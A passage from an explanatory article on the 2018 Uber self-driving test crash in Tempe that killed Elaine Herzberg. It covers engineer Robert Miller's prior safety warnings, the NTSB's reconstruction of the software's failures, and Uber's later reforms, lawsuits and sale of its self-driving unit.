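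Cutting the fleet would have made Miller's other requests practical. At the rates Miller cited, Uber was damaging about 14 cars a month, so grounding the fleet for one day each time would have idled it for about half the month. With 85% fewer miles, Uber would have damaged about two cars a month. Near misses would have fallen from as many as 100 a day to 15, few enough for a small team to study. Uber would have kept six of its 40 cars in Tempe, and its 254 drivers there could have filled both seats in each car around the clock.

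Miller acknowledged that his figure of 85% was a guess by writing "I suspect". But the plan did not depend on the exact number, because a cut of half or two-thirds would also have made it easier to review incidents and put two people in each car.

### The reply

The Information reported that only Miller's superior responded to his email. According to Linder, Uber said that a manager emailed Miller, promising to examine his claims and mentioning a plan for doing so. Both accounts could be true if that manager was Miller's superior, which seems likely.

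Futurism's *Warning Signs* went further and said the executives appeared to have ignored the warning. The evidence for that is thin, because Miller wrote on a Tuesday and the crash happened that Sunday night, with three full working days in between. The executives' silence over those days could mean that they were indifferent or that they had left the reply to a manager. However, neither account mentions any change to the tests before the crash.

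A source quoted by Gizmodo Australia supported Uber's statement that its safety review after the crash covered Miller's concerns. The NTSB's final report and operations report both describe Uber's reviews, but neither mentions Miller or his email. The NTSB adopted the final report 11 months after the email became public, so its investigators had time to learn of it. The NTSB based its findings about the second operator and the supervision of drivers on ATG's records, interviews and data from the car, so those findings support Miller's criticisms without relying on his account.

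### The crash of 18 March 2018

At 9:58 p.m., a Volvo XC90 was driving itself at about 44 mph on its second lap of the Tempe test route. Herzberg was walking her bicycle across the road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. Streetlights lit the road, and nothing blocked the safety driver's view of her. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
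|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead. The software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects her. The software now classifies her as an unknown, stationary object. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object. |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, first stationary and then travelling along the next lane. |
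| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible, and the software suppresses braking for one second. |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends. The car sounds an alert and starts a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | The safety driver turns the wheel. |
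| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph. |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded that object's history. It kept reclassifying Herzberg as she crossed, so it could not work out where she was going, even though she was moving steadily. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

ATG had designed the one-second suppression to prevent false alarms. Whenever avoiding a collision seemed to need braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or a very sudden increase in braking, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It did not warn the driver when this second began. If the danger remained afterwards, the software braked hard only if that would prevent the collision, not just to reduce its force.

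Without the delay, the car would still have hit Herzberg. The software could increase braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it would have needed more than a second to reach full force, and only 1.2 seconds remained. Braking earlier would have lowered the impact speed, which might have saved her life.

Leftlane News reported another possible motive for limiting the braking. Some former workers suggested that managers wanted a smooth demonstration ride for Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, because they feared he might close the unit if the car braked erratically. This is compatible with ATG's explanation, since false alarms would have made the ride rough.

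The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which ATG switched off whenever its software was driving. Volvo and ATG told investigators that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British organization, also found in a track test that the standard car would avoid the collision or slow down substantially.

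That left only the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

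The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It said three failings at ATG contributed to the crash: poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of drivers and inadequate measures against automation complacency. It attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture", which was essentially Miller's complaint. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transportation department. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote separately that the crash was "predictable and avoidable".

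### Would Miller's requests have prevented it?

A second person in the car would have had the best chance of preventing the crash. That person might have seen Herzberg and shouted, but a shout would have used up some of the few seconds available. The greater benefit would have come earlier in the trip. The driver streamed her show for 39 minutes on public roads, which she probably would not have done with a colleague in the next seat. Colleagues sometimes tolerate each other's bad habits, but it is hard to imagine one sitting through all of it without objecting.

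Cutting the fleet would have made the crash less likely. If Uber had kept 15% of its cars and used each one as before, there would have been roughly a 15% chance of that trip taking place. The risk per mile would have stayed the same, unless supervisors used the time this freed to check on drivers.

Grounding the fleet after every accident might have kept the car off the road that night, because accidents were so common. At the rate of damage Miller reported, stopping for two days each time would have left hardly any days for testing. Uber could not have run a large programme that way, so it would have had to shrink the fleet, make the cars safer or drop the rule.

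Immediate reviews could have helped in two ways, although neither was likely to work within five days. Engineers studying near misses with pedestrians might have noticed that the software could not anticipate jaywalkers. Supervisors who watched in-car video after each incident might have caught more drivers using phones. But this driver had a clean record, so a review prompted by other drivers' incidents would not have caught her.

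The authority to ground the fleet would have helped only if somebody had used it. If Miller had held it, he might have stopped the tests over the car on the sidewalk instead of writing to seven people about it. The cars would still have been parked on 18 March only if managers had not let them back out by then. Wider access to the incident database is less closely connected to the crash, though it might have helped more people see how often things went wrong.

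Better training would probably have done the least to prevent the crash, because the driver's experience and knowledge were not factors in it. She knew the rule against phones, which was also on posters in the drivers' lounge at Tempe. Training about complacency might have helped a little.

In the reported passages of the email, Miller blamed the technology in general terms and did not mention the suppressed braking, the disabled Volvo system, the loss of an object's history or the failure to anticipate jaywalkers. He probably worked on trucks, so he may not have known how the cars' software handled emergencies. His requests did not depend on knowing this, because a second person or a halt to testing protects the public even from faults nobody has found yet.

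### What Uber could have done in five days

Uber could have grounded the fleet within hours, as it did right after the crash, before anyone had established the cause. It could also have restored the second operator within a day or two, because drivers hired before the autumn of 2017 had trained for both seats. That would have meant parking some cars or shortening the testing day. Supervisors could have started checking the videos immediately.

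The technical repairs would have taken longer. To use Volvo's emergency braking alongside its own software, ATG had to change the frequency of its radars and work out with Volvo which system should control the brakes. ATG removed the braking suppression in stages, testing for false alarms as it went.

Uber's executives did not need to finish investigating Miller's claims before stopping the cars. He was a manager, and he had told them in writing that vehicles were hitting things routinely and that one had driven along a sidewalk. It would be unfair to expect them to investigate all of his claims in three working days, but a week's pause would have given them time to find out whether he was right.

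### The reviews and the return to the road

After the crash, Uber carried out an internal audit and commissioned an outside review of its safety culture. The law firm LeClairRyan and Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB, led the outside review, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018). They recommended unannounced checks on drivers, a senior manager for operational safety and better ways for staff to give feedback. They also warned that a safety culture takes time to build, even after a disaster.

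Their main recommendation was a safety management system, a formal set of procedures for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. Airlines have long used such systems. ATG began building one and told the NTSB in May 2019 that it would take four or five years to complete.

Uber published a safety report in November 2018. Safe Autonomy (2018), a specialist blog, welcomed its emphasis on safety culture and on training the people who supervised the cars. But according to the blog, it was hard to tell how thoroughly Uber had checked the hardware for critical functions, including the one that lets a person take over from the software.

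NTSB documents show that by the time ATG resumed testing on public roads on 20 December 2018, it had adopted much of what Miller wanted.

| Miller's request | ATG's practice after the restart |
|---|---|
| Two people in every car | Two "mission specialists" in every car |
| A fleet up to 85% smaller | Testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph |
| A halt after every accident | The NTSB described no such rule |
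| Immediate review of every incident | Automatic reports to supervisors when drivers looked away; the NTSB described no rule covering every incident |
| Authority for anyone to ground the fleet | Any employee could request a suspension of testing |
| Wider access to the incident database | The NTSB described no change |
| Better training | At least 30 hours of instruction and evaluation, with annual recertification |

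The restart was in some respects more cautious than Miller's plan. His reported requests would have let a smaller fleet continue at 45 mph in Tempe, whereas ATG kept its cars on a single slow loop and was still doing so in November 2019. Pennsylvania's guidance would have allowed one person per car at 25 mph, but ATG put two in each car.

ATG let employees request that the fleet be grounded, which was less than Miller had asked for. A manager still had to agree, and Miller had already found that managers could go days without acting on a serious incident. ATG did give safety staff more independence by moving them from the operations department to a separate safety department.

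Several of the most relevant changes Uber made were not among Miller's reported requests. A new camera sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. The chime would have sounded many times in Tempe, where the driver once looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. ATG also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, stopped suppressing its own braking, and programmed its software to account for jaywalkers.

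It is unclear how much of this Uber did because of Miller. Leftlane News noted that Uber had implemented many of his recommendations, but the crash itself was a reason to add a second operator, and both reviews called for changes to how ATG managed its drivers. The email may have influenced the internal audit, as Uber implied, without being the reason for any particular change.

Uber updated its safety report in August 2020. According to Transport Topics' *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*, the company published a framework for making a "safety case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to use. It also described new safety management procedures and set up an independent advisory board. These measures dealt with how Uber judged and explained the safety of its cars, while most of Miller's requests were about how it ran the tests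 day to day.

### The legal outcomes and the sale of ATG

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

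Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing there eight days after the crash, and Uber closed its Tempe operation that May. In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell ATG to Aurora, a self-driving vehicle company, and to invest $400 million in Aurora. The sale came more than three years before ATG had expected to finish its safety management system.
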